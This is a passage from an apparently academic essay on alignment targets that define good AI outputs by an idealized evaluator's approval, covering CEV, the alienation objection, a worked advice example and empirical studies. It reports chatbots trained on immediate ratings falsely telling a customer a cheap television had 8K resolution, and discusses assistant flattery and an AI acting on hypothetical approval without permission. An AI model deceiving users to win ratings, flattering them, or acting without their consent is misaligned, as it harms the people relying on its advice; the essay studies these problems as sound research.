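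Yudkowsky's first example of "thought faster" is just as modest. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see an easier way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky then extends the phrase to include thinking smarter, with more neurons if necessary, and accepts that this increases the distance.

The condition "were more the people we wished we were" changes what people care about. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition and calls this a medium-distance case. Fred would reject the plan without learning anything new about Steve, so this is a change in his values, but one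 he already wants.

Muehlhauser and Helm describe Anthony, a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. This clause would give Anthony the concern he wishes he had. The blunt person has no such wish, so the clause would leave her as she is. If CEV gives her empathy, it will probably do so through "knew more". That clause sounds more innocent than the one that openly changes people's values but, unlike that one, it doesn't start from their own wishes.

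Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means counting only the desires and traits that a person would want it to count. The blunt person could use this clause to exclude the empathy if her present wishes decide what counts. But Yudkowsky explains the clause as consistency under reflection, and an empathetic version of her might well want her empathy to count.

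The clause "had grown up farther together" adds other people to the extrapolation. Yudkowsky wants to know what we would become together rather than alone, because people develop by living and arguing with one another. Muehlhauser and Helm think this clause especially raises the question of which extrapolation procedure to use, and why.

The remaining clauses mostly concern what to do with the results. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and confused preference shared by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The process can rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favour something else.

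Yudkowsky did not want the AI to obey our very distant future selves without question, and he thought their warnings should count for more than their positive instructions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that these selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. Later in the same document, though, he moved these rules out of the core proposal and said only that they might appear in it.

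CEV is also meant for a much larger question than how an assistant should answer. Yudkowsky intended it as an "initial dynamic", a starting process for working out what people would want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a constitution or no AI at all.

Crazy88 and a co-author treat CEV for a single person as a method of estimation, but Yudkowsky's wording is less clear. He says all he can do is take the reply he would give under the conditions in his formula "and call it the right answer", which sounds like a definition. But he also says it may be hard to make our volition, as defined, match what we intuitively want, which suggests a standard that the definition could fail to meet.

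### Reflection without a time limit

At the extreme end of the range, the designer puts no limit on reflection. *Indirect decision theory* contains a compact example, in which the utility of a possible world *w* is how good the speaker would judge *w* to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Writing this utility as U(*w*), a powerful AI should choose the action *a* that maximizes its expected value:

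> E[U(*w*) | do(*a*)]

Here do(*a*) means that the AI performs *a*. The evaluator here judges entire worlds, and its judgement *defines* their utility. If the reflection makes the evaluator stop caring about human beings, human survival by this definition has no value except as a means to something else.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to specify a goal of this general kind precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. As far as Christiano knew, his was the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible for an AI to pursue without restrictions, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The goal amounted to a program that would output the value of an outcome if run for an extremely long time. No one would run it, so the AI would have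 to work out what it would output. The output depended on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike any who exist, and Christiano later thought the risk of changed motives was much greater here than with a few hours at a desk.

The table lists the proposals roughly from modest to extreme, starting with ordinary interpretation as a baseline.

| Proposal | Evaluator | Additions | What the evaluator judges | Role of the verdict |
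|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful interpretation of a request | The actual user | None | The response | Estimates what the user wants |
| Approval after a few hours | A human overseer | Time | Single actions | Determines the AI's choice, but estimates which action is better |
| Informed preferences | The user | Information and instrumental rationality | The AI's conduct | Defines what the AI should do |
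| Human assisted by copies | One person, many times over | Help from copies | Any question put to the person | Defines the person's enlightened judgement |
| CEV | Humanity | Knowledge, better thinking, wished-for character and shared growth | What should replace the initial AI | Open to both readings |
| Unlimited idealized reflection | A person after the process | Whatever the process adds | Whole possible worlds | Defines utility |

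The assisted human is the hardest proposal to classify. Each copy is the ordinary Hugh with his ordinary concerns, so at the level of individual copies, this is among the most modest proposals in the table. But the 111,000 copies who assess the bridge might together reach a conclusion that no single Hugh could reach or check. Hugh might find that conclusion incomprehensible even though he would recognize everyone who contributed to it.

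## Does the same gap appear when an idealized evaluator judges AI outputs?

Users may benefit from an idealized evaluator's conclusion without being able to follow it, much as patients benefit from diagnoses they don't understand. The alienation objection raises a different worry, which is that the evaluator's approval may rest on cares the user doesn't have. Rosati's argument was about what is good for a person. Adapted to AI outputs, it runs like this:

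1. An output meant to help a user is good only if it serves something the user could care about under ordinary optimal conditions, meaning when calm and aware of the available information.
2. On an output-based definition of alignment, an output is good if and only if an idealized evaluator would approve of it.
3. To judge some outputs, the evaluator must grasp what the resulting life would be like, which takes experiences or emotional capacities that the user lacks.
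4. Acquiring these changes what the evaluator cares about.
5. The evaluator approves or disapproves according to its own cares.
6. So the evaluator may approve of an output that serves nothing the user could care about under ordinary optimal conditions.
7. So the definition can count an output as good when it isn't.

Premise 2 states the definition. Premise 4 has the same support as in Rosati's original argument if the evaluator has a roughly human mind. Premises 1, 3 and 5 need new support.

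Premise 1 applies the alienation constraint to outputs, whereas Railton proposed it only for well-being. Some good outputs aren't good for the user. If a man asks an AI for the new address of a former partner who is hiding from him, refusing may be the best output even if it serves nothing he cares about. The premise therefore covers only outputs meant to help the user.

Philosophers dispute the constraint even for well-being. Sarch (2010) rejects it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, keeps Railton's idea but thinks the leading version, on which nothing is good for people unless they value it, is too demanding. He imagines someone who constantly enjoys eating, dancing, reading and playing, but never values the enjoyment. He finds it hard to believe that this life is no better for the person than one spent staring blankly at a wall. He would require only that the person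 have some positive feeling in connection with the thing. Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her, has no such feeling in connection with them, so a theory on which they were good for her would be alienating.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the task, because an evaluator can check a proof without imagining anybody's life. Whether premise 5 holds depends on what the designer asks the evaluator to do, because an evaluator can apply a standard that it doesn't share.

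### A choice between staying and moving

An invented example shows how an evaluator could approve of an answer that doesn't match what the user cares about. Nadia asks an AI whether to stay in her home town (plan P) or move across the country for a demanding job (plan Q). She cares about closeness to her family and about achievement, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. She believes that staying would score 6 out of 10 for closeness and 4 for achievement, and that moving would score 5 and 9. The weighted totals are 5.4 for P and 6.2 for Q, so she leans towards moving.

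Nadia is wrong about closeness. She assumes her parents would visit every month, but they no longer like to fly, and she doesn't know that her sister is about to move back to town. The true scores are 8 and 4 for staying, and 2 and 9 for moving. With her weights unchanged, P wins by 6.8 to 4.1.

Suppose the designer gives an idealized Nadia full acquaintance with both lives as well as the facts. Because she has felt what it is like to do the job well, she gives closeness a weight of 0.2 and achievement a weight of 0.8. Q now wins by 7.6 to 4.8.

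| Whose verdict? | Weights (closeness, achievement) | P (stay) | Q (move) | Margin of P over Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia with her present beliefs | 0.7, 0.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 | −0.8 |
| Nadia with the facts corrected | 0.7, 0.3 | 6.8 | 4.1 | +2.7 |
| Nadia after full acquaintance | 0.2, 0.8 | 4.8 | 7.6 | −2.8 |

Correcting Nadia's beliefs raises P's margin over Q by 3.5, and the change in values then lowers it by 5.5. The final verdict matches her uninformed verdict but overrules the one she would reach with corrected beliefs. A designer who tested the evaluator by checking whether it agreed with users would find no problem. Nadia probably wouldn't notice one either, and might take the AI's agreement as a sign that her parents will visit.

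Loeb argues that Railton can accommodate the idea that information improves our desires only through an idealization that undermines his own internalism. Nadia's case shows how a designer could run into the same problem. Adding facts brings the advice closer to what Nadia cares about, but adding acquaintance in the hope of improving the advice further moves it away again.

Not every value change would do this. With the true scores, P's margin is 11*w* − 5, where *w* is the weight on closeness, so P wins when *w* is above 5/11, or about 0.45. If acquaintance had lowered Nadia's weight on closeness only to 0.5, the evaluator would still have recommended staying.

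The split between 3.5 and 5.5 also depends on correcting Nadia's beliefs first. If her weights change first, that change takes 3.0 off P's margin and correcting her beliefs then adds back only 1.0, because a mistake about closeness matters little to someone who cares little about it. The total change is the same in either order, but correcting beliefs first makes more sense here because we want to know what the facts imply for Nadia as she is.

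The example also shows a weakness in the transferred argument. Nadia cares about achievement, so plan Q engages her to some degree. That satisfies Fanciullo's version of the constraint, and Railton only asked for something a person would find attractive "in some degree". The evaluator has only changed the relative weight of two things she already cares about. To object to this, a critic needs the stronger premise that advice given on a user's behalf should rank options by the weight the user actually gives to each thing they care about.

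This premise seems plausible for a reason that has little to do with theories of well-being. A financial adviser who invests a cautious client's savings according to his own taste for risk does his job badly, even though the client likes money. An AI that acts for Nadia has a similar role. Someone who rejects the alienation constraint, as Sarch does, could still accept that an assistant shouldn't quietly replace the priorities of the person it assists.

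### Can anyone read off what a person cares about?

The main doubt about the example is whether we could identify Nadia's weights separately from her beliefs. Yudkowsky's suggestion for the bleach case, in his comment under crazy88's post, also depends on being able to separate the two.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith denies that human minds work like this. He contrasts them with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into a "utility function slot". We could make Clippy far better informed and more intelligent without changing the slot, then check that it still wanted paperclips. But we would not need to idealize Clippy to find out what it values, because we could just read the slot.

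In Carlsmith's view, humans have no such slot, and their beliefs, values, habits of thought and rules of thumb are jumbled together. People who define value by idealization hope to turn this jumble into something that plays the same role as Clippy's slot. They can't require the idealization procedure to preserve a person's values, because they define those values as whatever it produces.

There might be this sort of mixture behind Nadia's 0.7. Suppose she cares about being close to her family partly because she thinks her father needs her. She then learns that he manages well and finds her visits tiring, and closeness comes to matter less to her. Her values have changed if she cared about closeness itself, but if she cared about being useful to her father, we have only corrected a belief. She may never have asked herself which it was, and there may be no fact about it for an AI to discover.

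Carlsmith lists several cases that people use to motivate idealization, and most are less simple than the bleach case. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, and lacks only the fact that it is a robot with no feelings. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject her feelings if she knew they came from wanting to impress a friend. Denny plans to buy a grand piano, although he knows the same $10,000 would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. Carlsmith sometimes wonders whether too much of idealization's appeal comes from people mistaking it for the kind of factual correction that Alfred needs.

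Denny's case should trouble critics of idealization. Like the blunt person, he already has the relevant information, and only vividness would change his mind, yet many people would welcome the change. One difference is that Denny presumably already cares about strangers' lives but isn't thinking about them, whereas the blunt person doesn't care how her friends feel. But to say this, we have to judge what Denny really cares about, and Carlsmith thinks we can't just look that up.

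If Carlsmith is right, a critic can't always show that an evaluator's verdict comes from value change, and a designer can't promise that idealization will only inform people. Even so, the distinction between informing people and changing their values is clear in some cases. On any view, Alfred's mistake about the puppy is a false belief, and a month of hypnosis that left Nadia indifferent to her family would change her values. Nadia's original example falls between these, and how much it resembles hypnosis depends on why acquaintance led her to give closeness less weight.

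Some evidence also suggests that people want more from an AI advisor than a ranking calculated from their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants favoured an advisor that reasoned from the values they preferred, even when it recommended an option that their measured values did not favour. The measurements may have been only a rough guide to what participants cared about, or people may care about an advisor's reasons as well as its conclusion. Either way, a designer shouldn't treat a figure such as 0.7 as an exact measure of what someone wants from an advisor.

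### Galaxy Joe and the well-informed dog

Nadia's idealized self at least recommends something she can understand. Carlsmith thinks a being with full information would be much stranger, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines in very complex patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal in terms Carlsmith understands. He says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, he replies that the closest short answer is no.

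Carlsmith can create either this world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but galaxy Joe insists that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He asks whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he can't, or has become something alien that started out as him.

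An AI that defined good outputs by galaxy Joe's approval would build the mirrors. Carlsmith would approve after the process, but that doesn't settle whether the AI should build them, because he might also approve of almost anything after thorough enough brainwashing. The strangeness of the mirrors doesn't settle it either. A medieval farmer who watched a mathematician make marks on a board all day might wonder why anyone would want to live like that, and he would be missing something. To a user, a worthless output can look the same as a valuable one he doesn't understand, and he can't use the evaluator's approval to tell them apart.

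Carlsmith asks what a dog or an ant would want if it were fully informed. The question challenges the flattering assumption that we would grow into our idealized selves. We could perhaps enlarge a dog's mind until it understood everything, but it would seem odd to ask the resulting being whether to have the original dog put down. Carlsmith asks whether humans are any different, and if so, why. He admits that this is more of a hazy suspicion than a precise objection.

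People have views about what they would like to become. The quick-tempered man wants to be patient, whereas Fido presumably has no opinion about acquiring a larger mind. This gives some idealized people an authority that the enlarged Fido lacks, but only when the actual person would welcome the changes that produced them, and few people have formed a view about becoming a galaxy.

Fido's case also shows how much we can do with belief correction alone. A vet knows that the lump on Fido's leg is harmless and that the tablets will upset his stomach. She uses these facts to help him get what he already likes, such as food, walks and company, without needing to ask what he would want if he understood veterinary science.

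Rosati (1995) notes that full-information accounts appear to supply a standard for comparing very different lives, even if people can't use it to make choices. Philosophers can accept an unusable standard, since they may only want to know what makes it true that one life is better than another. But a powerful AI might be able to estimate the standard and act on it. If it did, the idealized evaluator's opinions, such as galaxy Joe's opinion of puppies, would affect what the AI does.

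### How judging outputs differs from judging lives

Judging many AI outputs requires no acquaintance with whole lives. An evaluator who checks a proof needs to know whether each step follows, and one who checks a bug fix needs to know whether the program now works. More time and knowledge make these judgements more reliable, and a change in what the evaluator enjoys or admires doesn't affect them. The alienation objection doesn't arise in these cases because premise 3 is false of them.

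The designer still has to ask the right question. If galaxy Joe has lost interest in human mathematics, he may agree that a proof is valid and yet disapprove of anyone spending an afternoon on it. His answer is useful if the designer asks whether the proof is correct, but it might not be if the designer asks whether he approves of the output all things considered.

Some everyday tasks involve values but cause little difficulty. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. They say people often know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort in these cases. If a user says she will pay up to £40 to save an hour on a train journey, a better-informed evaluator can find trains she doesn't know about without changing her trade-off.

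Another difference is that the evaluator may not be a version of the user. Norlin compares full-information accounts to a standard account of colour, on which something is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Likewise, something is good if it would look good to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Norlin finds it natural that the judge of what is good for a particular person should be that person. Developers, by contrast, often hire people to rate answers.

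Alienation can be less likely here because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, these raters typically judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, rather than report what they would want as users. A rater can decide that a vegetarian recipe meets a request for one without wanting to eat it. If an idealized rater only applies such a standard more accurately, the changes in the rater's own tastes need not matter, and premise 5 fails.

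But someone has to interpret the standard. Suppose a rater who knows all the facts must decide which answer to Nadia is more helpful. If the rater weighs closeness at 0.2 and achievement at 0.8, they will prefer the answer that recommends moving, just as the idealized Nadia does, even though only the rater's information has been idealized. Railton's formula at least guarantees that the judge starts out as the person whose good is in question. A designer who uses a stranger as the judge gives up that guarantee, so the stranger has to judge by what the user cares about rather than by their own cares.

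A wrong answer from an AI can also harm the user who follows it. If Rosati is right that a full-information account gives the wrong answer about someone's life, the account is false, but that person is no worse off. Nadia, however, would end up thousands of kilometres from her family if she followed her AI's wrong answer, and she would still have the weights she had before. By those weights, her new life would score 4.1, when she could have had one that scored 6.8.

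The move might also change her. After ten years in the job she may care about achievement as much as her idealized self did, and be glad that she went. Her being glad would not necessarily show that the evaluator was right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through their interactions with AI systems. If alignment only means satisfying people's expressed preferences, a system that respects their agency looks the same as one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

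Yudkowsky discusses an extreme version in the comments under crazy88's post. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He would rather it modeled how his *present* values judge his possible futures, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have. For Nadia, this would mean asking how much it matters to her today that a future Nadia achieves her ambitions. It might matter quite a lot, which would give the move some support, but that support would come from what she actually cares about.

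An evaluator's approval isn't the user's permission either. Murphy compares doubts about the authority of hypothetical selves with a familiar doubt about Rawls, that agreements made by imaginary people can bind real ones. If an AI sold Nadia's flat because a fully informed Nadia would approve, it would still seem to lack her permission, even if its reasoning were perfect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also reports that people weren't necessarily willing to delegate tasks to an advisor that matched them in both its decisions and its reasons. More of them opted out in roles that gave the AI more autonomy.

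### Defining what is good and estimating it

Crazy88 and a co-author offer a different defence, arguing that an evaluator used only to estimate what is good can make errors that would be unacceptable in one used to define it. Their example is a parliament in which versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. No member has experienced every life, so some will probably misjudge the lives they haven't led. Crazy88 and the co-author suggest that these errors might be enough to reject the parliament as a definition of the good. Whether it still works as an estimate depends on whether it knows enough to bring about what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live".

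A defender can also repair known faults in an estimate. Yudkowsky suspects that Sobel's better-off-dead problem arises because people judge their situation against what they are used to. Experiments suggest that a loss typically hurts about two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Yudkowsky would convert these comparative reactions into judgements about the outcomes themselves, which he thinks is necessary anyway because the comparative reactions are inconsistent. An evaluator used to a much better existence could then recognize an improvement in an ordinary life as a large gain for the person living it.

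This is a sensible way to treat an estimate, but there has to be something to estimate. We can call an evaluator slightly wrong about Nadia only if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the evaluator's approval. "Nice Place to Live" names this right answer but doesn't explain what would make it right.

If the target is what Nadia's actual cares imply once we correct her beliefs, the right answer is to stay, and the evaluator with full acquaintance recommends the worse plan. Averaging across evaluators won't fix this, because random errors tend to cancel out but value change can push every evaluator in the same direction. If we consult a thousand idealized Nadias who have all come to weigh closeness at 0.2, all of them will recommend moving.

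The target could instead be an objective account of well-being. Gabriel notes that nobody can measure a person's interests directly, but that philosophy, psychology and economics all provide evidence about what makes lives go well. The evaluator would then be like a doctor, and what it has come to care about might help it see what matters. But the designer would have to defend the account of well-being, and the evaluator's approval would no longer be what makes an output good. The designer would also need a reason to think idealized evaluators track well-being more reliably than ordinary ones.

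The designer can't make the target whatever a still more idealized evaluator would approve of. The original objection would apply to this evaluator too, since its approval would define the right answer and it might have changed even more than the first.

Even with a suitable target, how much error is tolerable depends on how the AI uses the estimate. Suppose an evaluator judges 999 possible outputs correctly but overrates one so much that it gets the highest rating. An AI that picks an output at random will rarely choose the overrated one, while an AI that searches for the highest rating will choose it every time. So the defence works better for an evaluator that checks a few ordinary answers than for one whose approval a powerful AI tries to maximize.

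### What it costs not to idealize

It is still unsafe for an AI to rely on people's judgements as they are. Without idealization, the AI tells Nadia to move because she believes her parents will visit, hands over the bleach, and recommends milk to Lonnie when he is dehydrated. It follows each person's opinion, but all three end up with less of what they care about.

People also make mistakes of reasoning. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) discusses people who choose in circles. Someone might choose flat A over flat B, B over C, and C over A, while agreeing that nobody should have circular preferences. An AI that only imitates these choices copies the mistake rather than serving the person's actual interests. The paper argues for building in the principle that preferences shouldn't be circular, so that a system can infer that someone who chose A over B and B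 over C would choose A over C, without asking. Even this small correction can involve a value judgement, because someone who has already chosen in a circle has to give up one of the choices, and logic doesn't settle which.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers the wider harms of training AI systems on what users reward in the moment, including flattery, a habit of seeing other people's gains as losses, declining trust in institutions and narrow moral concern. Some of these are warnings rather than measured effects. Flattery is easy to imagine in Nadia's case, because she would probably rate an assistant that congratulated her on the new job higher than one that mentioned her parents' dislike of flying.

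This is why Gabriel saw advantages in applying a "corrective lens" to people's expressed preferences, although he went on to reject informed preferences as the goal. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, think he dismissed idealized preferences too quickly. They seem right if the alternative is to take people's preferences exactly as expressed.

But most of these problems come from failing to correct mistaken beliefs and inconsistencies, and an AI can avoid them without making an evaluator care about new things. Correcting only these errors has a drawback for people like Denny. He knows what $10,000 could do for others, and only a more vivid sense of their lives would stop him from buying the piano. A designer who is wary of value change has to accept that an AI will sometimes help him buy it.

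### Checkable facts, personal advice and decisions for many people

The gap does not appear when a task has a checkable answer, such as proving a theorem, fixing a bug, translating a train timetable or determining whether a glass contains bleach. For these tasks, designers can make the evaluator as knowledgeable as they like, provided they ask it to judge the answer's correctness rather than the person who asked.

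The gap is usually modest for personal advice, because most requests resemble Lonnie's more than Nadia's. The user has a settled aim and lacks some information. The gap widens as the options differ more in the kind of person the user would become. A new recipe is unlikely to change what anyone cares about, a new career might, and entering a convent very probably will. The gap also depends on whether the user's cares favor different options. If staying had been better for both closeness and achievement, no change in how Nadia weighed them could have reversed the advice.

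Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when someone's preferences shift because of a free choice or a transformation, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. An evaluator with more information can tell Nadia what each life would be like, but information alone doesn't determine which set of weights she should use. Advice still leaves her some protection, because she can argue with it, ignore it or move home after a year.

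The gap is most severe when an AI makes decisions that shape many lives. These decisions affect almost everything people care about, so judging them may require an evaluator much more like galaxy Joe than like a well-briefed user. Those affected can't easily ignore the result, and some results can't be undone. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticizes CEV for assuming that a hypothetical, idealized state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now, and for giving that state precedence.

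As a safeguard, CEV would have the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza topping. This protects people from having one group's extrapolated wishes imposed on everyone else, but not from a change that extrapolation produces in everyone. If full acquaintance lowered the weight on closeness from 0.7 to 0.2 in everyone, their extrapolated wishes would agree almost unanimously, and the AI would act on them against the actual wishes of almost everyone alive.

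Some recent writers avoid giving an idealized evaluator so much to decide. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at a messier world in which many actors pursue different goals, and doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. In *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, Carlsmith rejects the idea that we must build AIs we would trust to become dictators of the universe, whose values on reflection would have to be "exactly right". If no AI becomes such a dictator, a mistake about what people would want on reflection will affect fewer people, and they will have more chances to correct it.

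## What happens to people's judgements when they learn or experience more?

Nadia's figures were invented, and researchers can't measure real ones because nobody has ever been fully informed. They can only study partial cases, such as by telling people how a choice turned out, giving them a weekend of briefings and argument, or comparing people who live with an illness to people who have only read about it.

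When someone's judgement changes, they may have corrected a false belief, changed what they value, or both. A study can isolate the effect of correcting beliefs by giving people new facts while holding their aims fixed. To isolate changes in values, it would have to compare people who agree about the facts but differ in experience. This is much harder, because living through something also teaches people facts about it.

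### Learning how a purchase turned out

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People usually give these ratings before they know how the chatbot's advice will work out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected in *RLHS* that this rewards chatbots for raising false hopes. In their alternative, a language model simulates what the user would do with the advice and what would happen next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before rating the advice.

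They tested the idea on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer has three options and one essential requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of every option, but the customer has to ask about them. This let Liang and colleagues score each choice by what they call its true utility:

- A customer who chooses nothing scores 0.
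- A customer whose choice lacks the required feature scores −1.
- A customer whose choice has the feature scores the lowest price of any option that has it, divided by the price paid.

In one conversation, a customer was choosing between three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while the third cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. The $1,438 set scored 1 and the $1,860 set scored about 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

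In training, a language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customers and the raters, and each chatbot learned from 10,000 of its comparisons. In the shopping task, a smaller model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

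Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. Participants received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
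|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. The first group's ratings then fell by more than a point. This is a clear case of belief correction, because the experimenters assigned the requirement and kept it the same throughout. The fixed requirement also meant that the study could not have detected value change, such as a participant deciding that they would rather spend the money on something other than a television.

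The mathematical model behind the method has the same limit. Liang and colleagues write the user's utility as a discounted sum of rewards:

> U = Σ γ^*t* r(*s*, *a*; θ)

Here *s* is the state of the world at time *t*, *a* is what the user does, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and θ stands for the user's preferences. The foresight value of an interaction is its expected utility according to the user's own beliefs, which the chatbot may have distorted. The hindsight value uses estimates from a separate model of the world instead. Both calculations use the same θ, so any gain from switching to hindsight must come from better estimates.

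They also prove that an evaluator who sees enough of the outcome will give feedback arbitrarily close to ideal feedback. If the evaluator sees *N* steps, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most γ^(*N*+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For example, if γ is 0.9 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10, and the error is at most about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty.

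This feedback approaches an ideal, the verdict of someone who has seen everything and still has the same preferences. If ten years in a demanding job would change Nadia's preferences, her present and later preferences each have their own ideal verdict, and the theorem gives no reason to favour either. Simulated hindsight may have an advantage here, because an evaluator who reads about the ten years is less likely to change than one who lives through them, although the reader also learns less about what those years are like.

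Carlsmith doubts that people have anything like a utility function slot, and the same doubt applies to θ. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes the view that people form preferences in new situations by reflecting on what they value. This seems more plausible for choosing a career than for choosing a television with one required feature.

The hindsight in these experiments was incomplete even as a way of correcting beliefs. In one failed conversation, a customer needed adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer chose it. Finding out that its racks were adjustable would not have shown the customer that the cheaper machine had them too.

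### Living with an illness

Health economists have long compared people who have a condition with people who only imagine it. They value each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One way to find a state's value is to ask how many years in full health someone would accept in place of a longer time in that state.

Sackett and Torrance used this method in *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public* (1978). A random sample of the public valued lifelong dialysis at about 0.39, which makes ten years on dialysis worth about four healthy years. Dialysis patients valued it at about 0.56, which makes the same ten years worth between five and six healthy years.

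Researchers do not always find such a gap. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* reports that one meta-analysis found no significant difference between patients' values and the public's, while a later, more extensive one suggested that the two differ.

These comparisons involve different people, so they cannot show that illness changed anybody's mind. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that researchers must decide both whose values to ask for and whether people should value their own state or a hypothetical one. When patients value their own dialysis and the public values imagined dialysis, the two groups differ in both respects. The gap could come from corrected beliefs, changed values or neither.

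One explanation is that healthy people are bad at predicting how happy they would be with an illness, because they think about what it would take away and forget how much of life would stay the same. Riis and colleagues (2005) tested this with 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar backgrounds, who recorded their moods several times a day for a week. The patients' average mood was close to that of the healthy group, although healthy people expected patients to be much less happy. To this extent, the public's low valuation comes from a false belief, which better information could correct.

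Another explanation is that patients adapt. They may learn to manage their treatment so that it disrupts their days less, or they may change what they want. A healthy person could take account of the first kind of adaptation without caring about anything new. As an example of the second kind, *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments about whose valuations are most accurate, quotes Menzel's observation that some patients make their happiness "a function only of what they come to see as achievable". A keen mountaineer on dialysis might stop minding that she can't climb. Her higher valuation would then partly reflect a change in values, and a healthy mountaineer could know all about that change and still dread being unable to climb.

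Patients may also use the scale differently. Someone who has known severe pain may call a bad headache mild. This is a serious problem for ratings such as "good" or "poor", but less of one for Sackett and Torrance's figures, because a year in full health is the same length for everyone. *Whom should we ask?* also quotes the suggestion that people with multiple sclerosis may find minor daily frustrations easier to bear. This is harder to classify, because if small annoyances really do bother them less, the change is not only in how they use words.

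Evidence from people who have recovered makes it less likely that experience only informs people's judgements. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith and colleagues 2006) compared people living with a colostomy, in which the bowel empties into a bag through the abdomen, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy less than the current patients did, though both groups had lived with one. The former patients may have forgotten what it was like, or they may have judged it by the standards of their restored health. An ideal advisor who looks back on many lives could face the same problem. The second explanation resembles the worry that an advisor used to something better would think ordinary people better off dead.

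Governments must choose whose valuations to use even though the explanation is unsettled. According to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, the British and Dutch agencies that assess new treatments favour the public's valuations, while Sweden's prefers those of patients. Supporters of the public's valuations point out that the public pays for the health service. Supporters of patients' valuations reply that the service exists to improve patients' health and that patients know what their condition is like.

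The choice between the public's valuations and patients' valuations affects which treatments look worthwhile. Keeping someone alive on dialysis for ten years is worth 3.9 healthy years by the public's valuation and 5.6 by the patients'. Replacing those ten years with full health therefore gains 6.1 healthy years by the public's valuation but only 4.4 by the patients'. Using patients' valuations strengthens the case for dialysis and weakens the case for a cure.

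*A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* proposes that a suitable measurement method could greatly reduce the effect of adaptation and eventually eliminate it. Better methods might well remove differences in how people use a scale. But if patients have come to care about different things, eliminating the effect means discounting what they now care about, and a measurement method alone cannot justify that.

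### A weekend of information and argument

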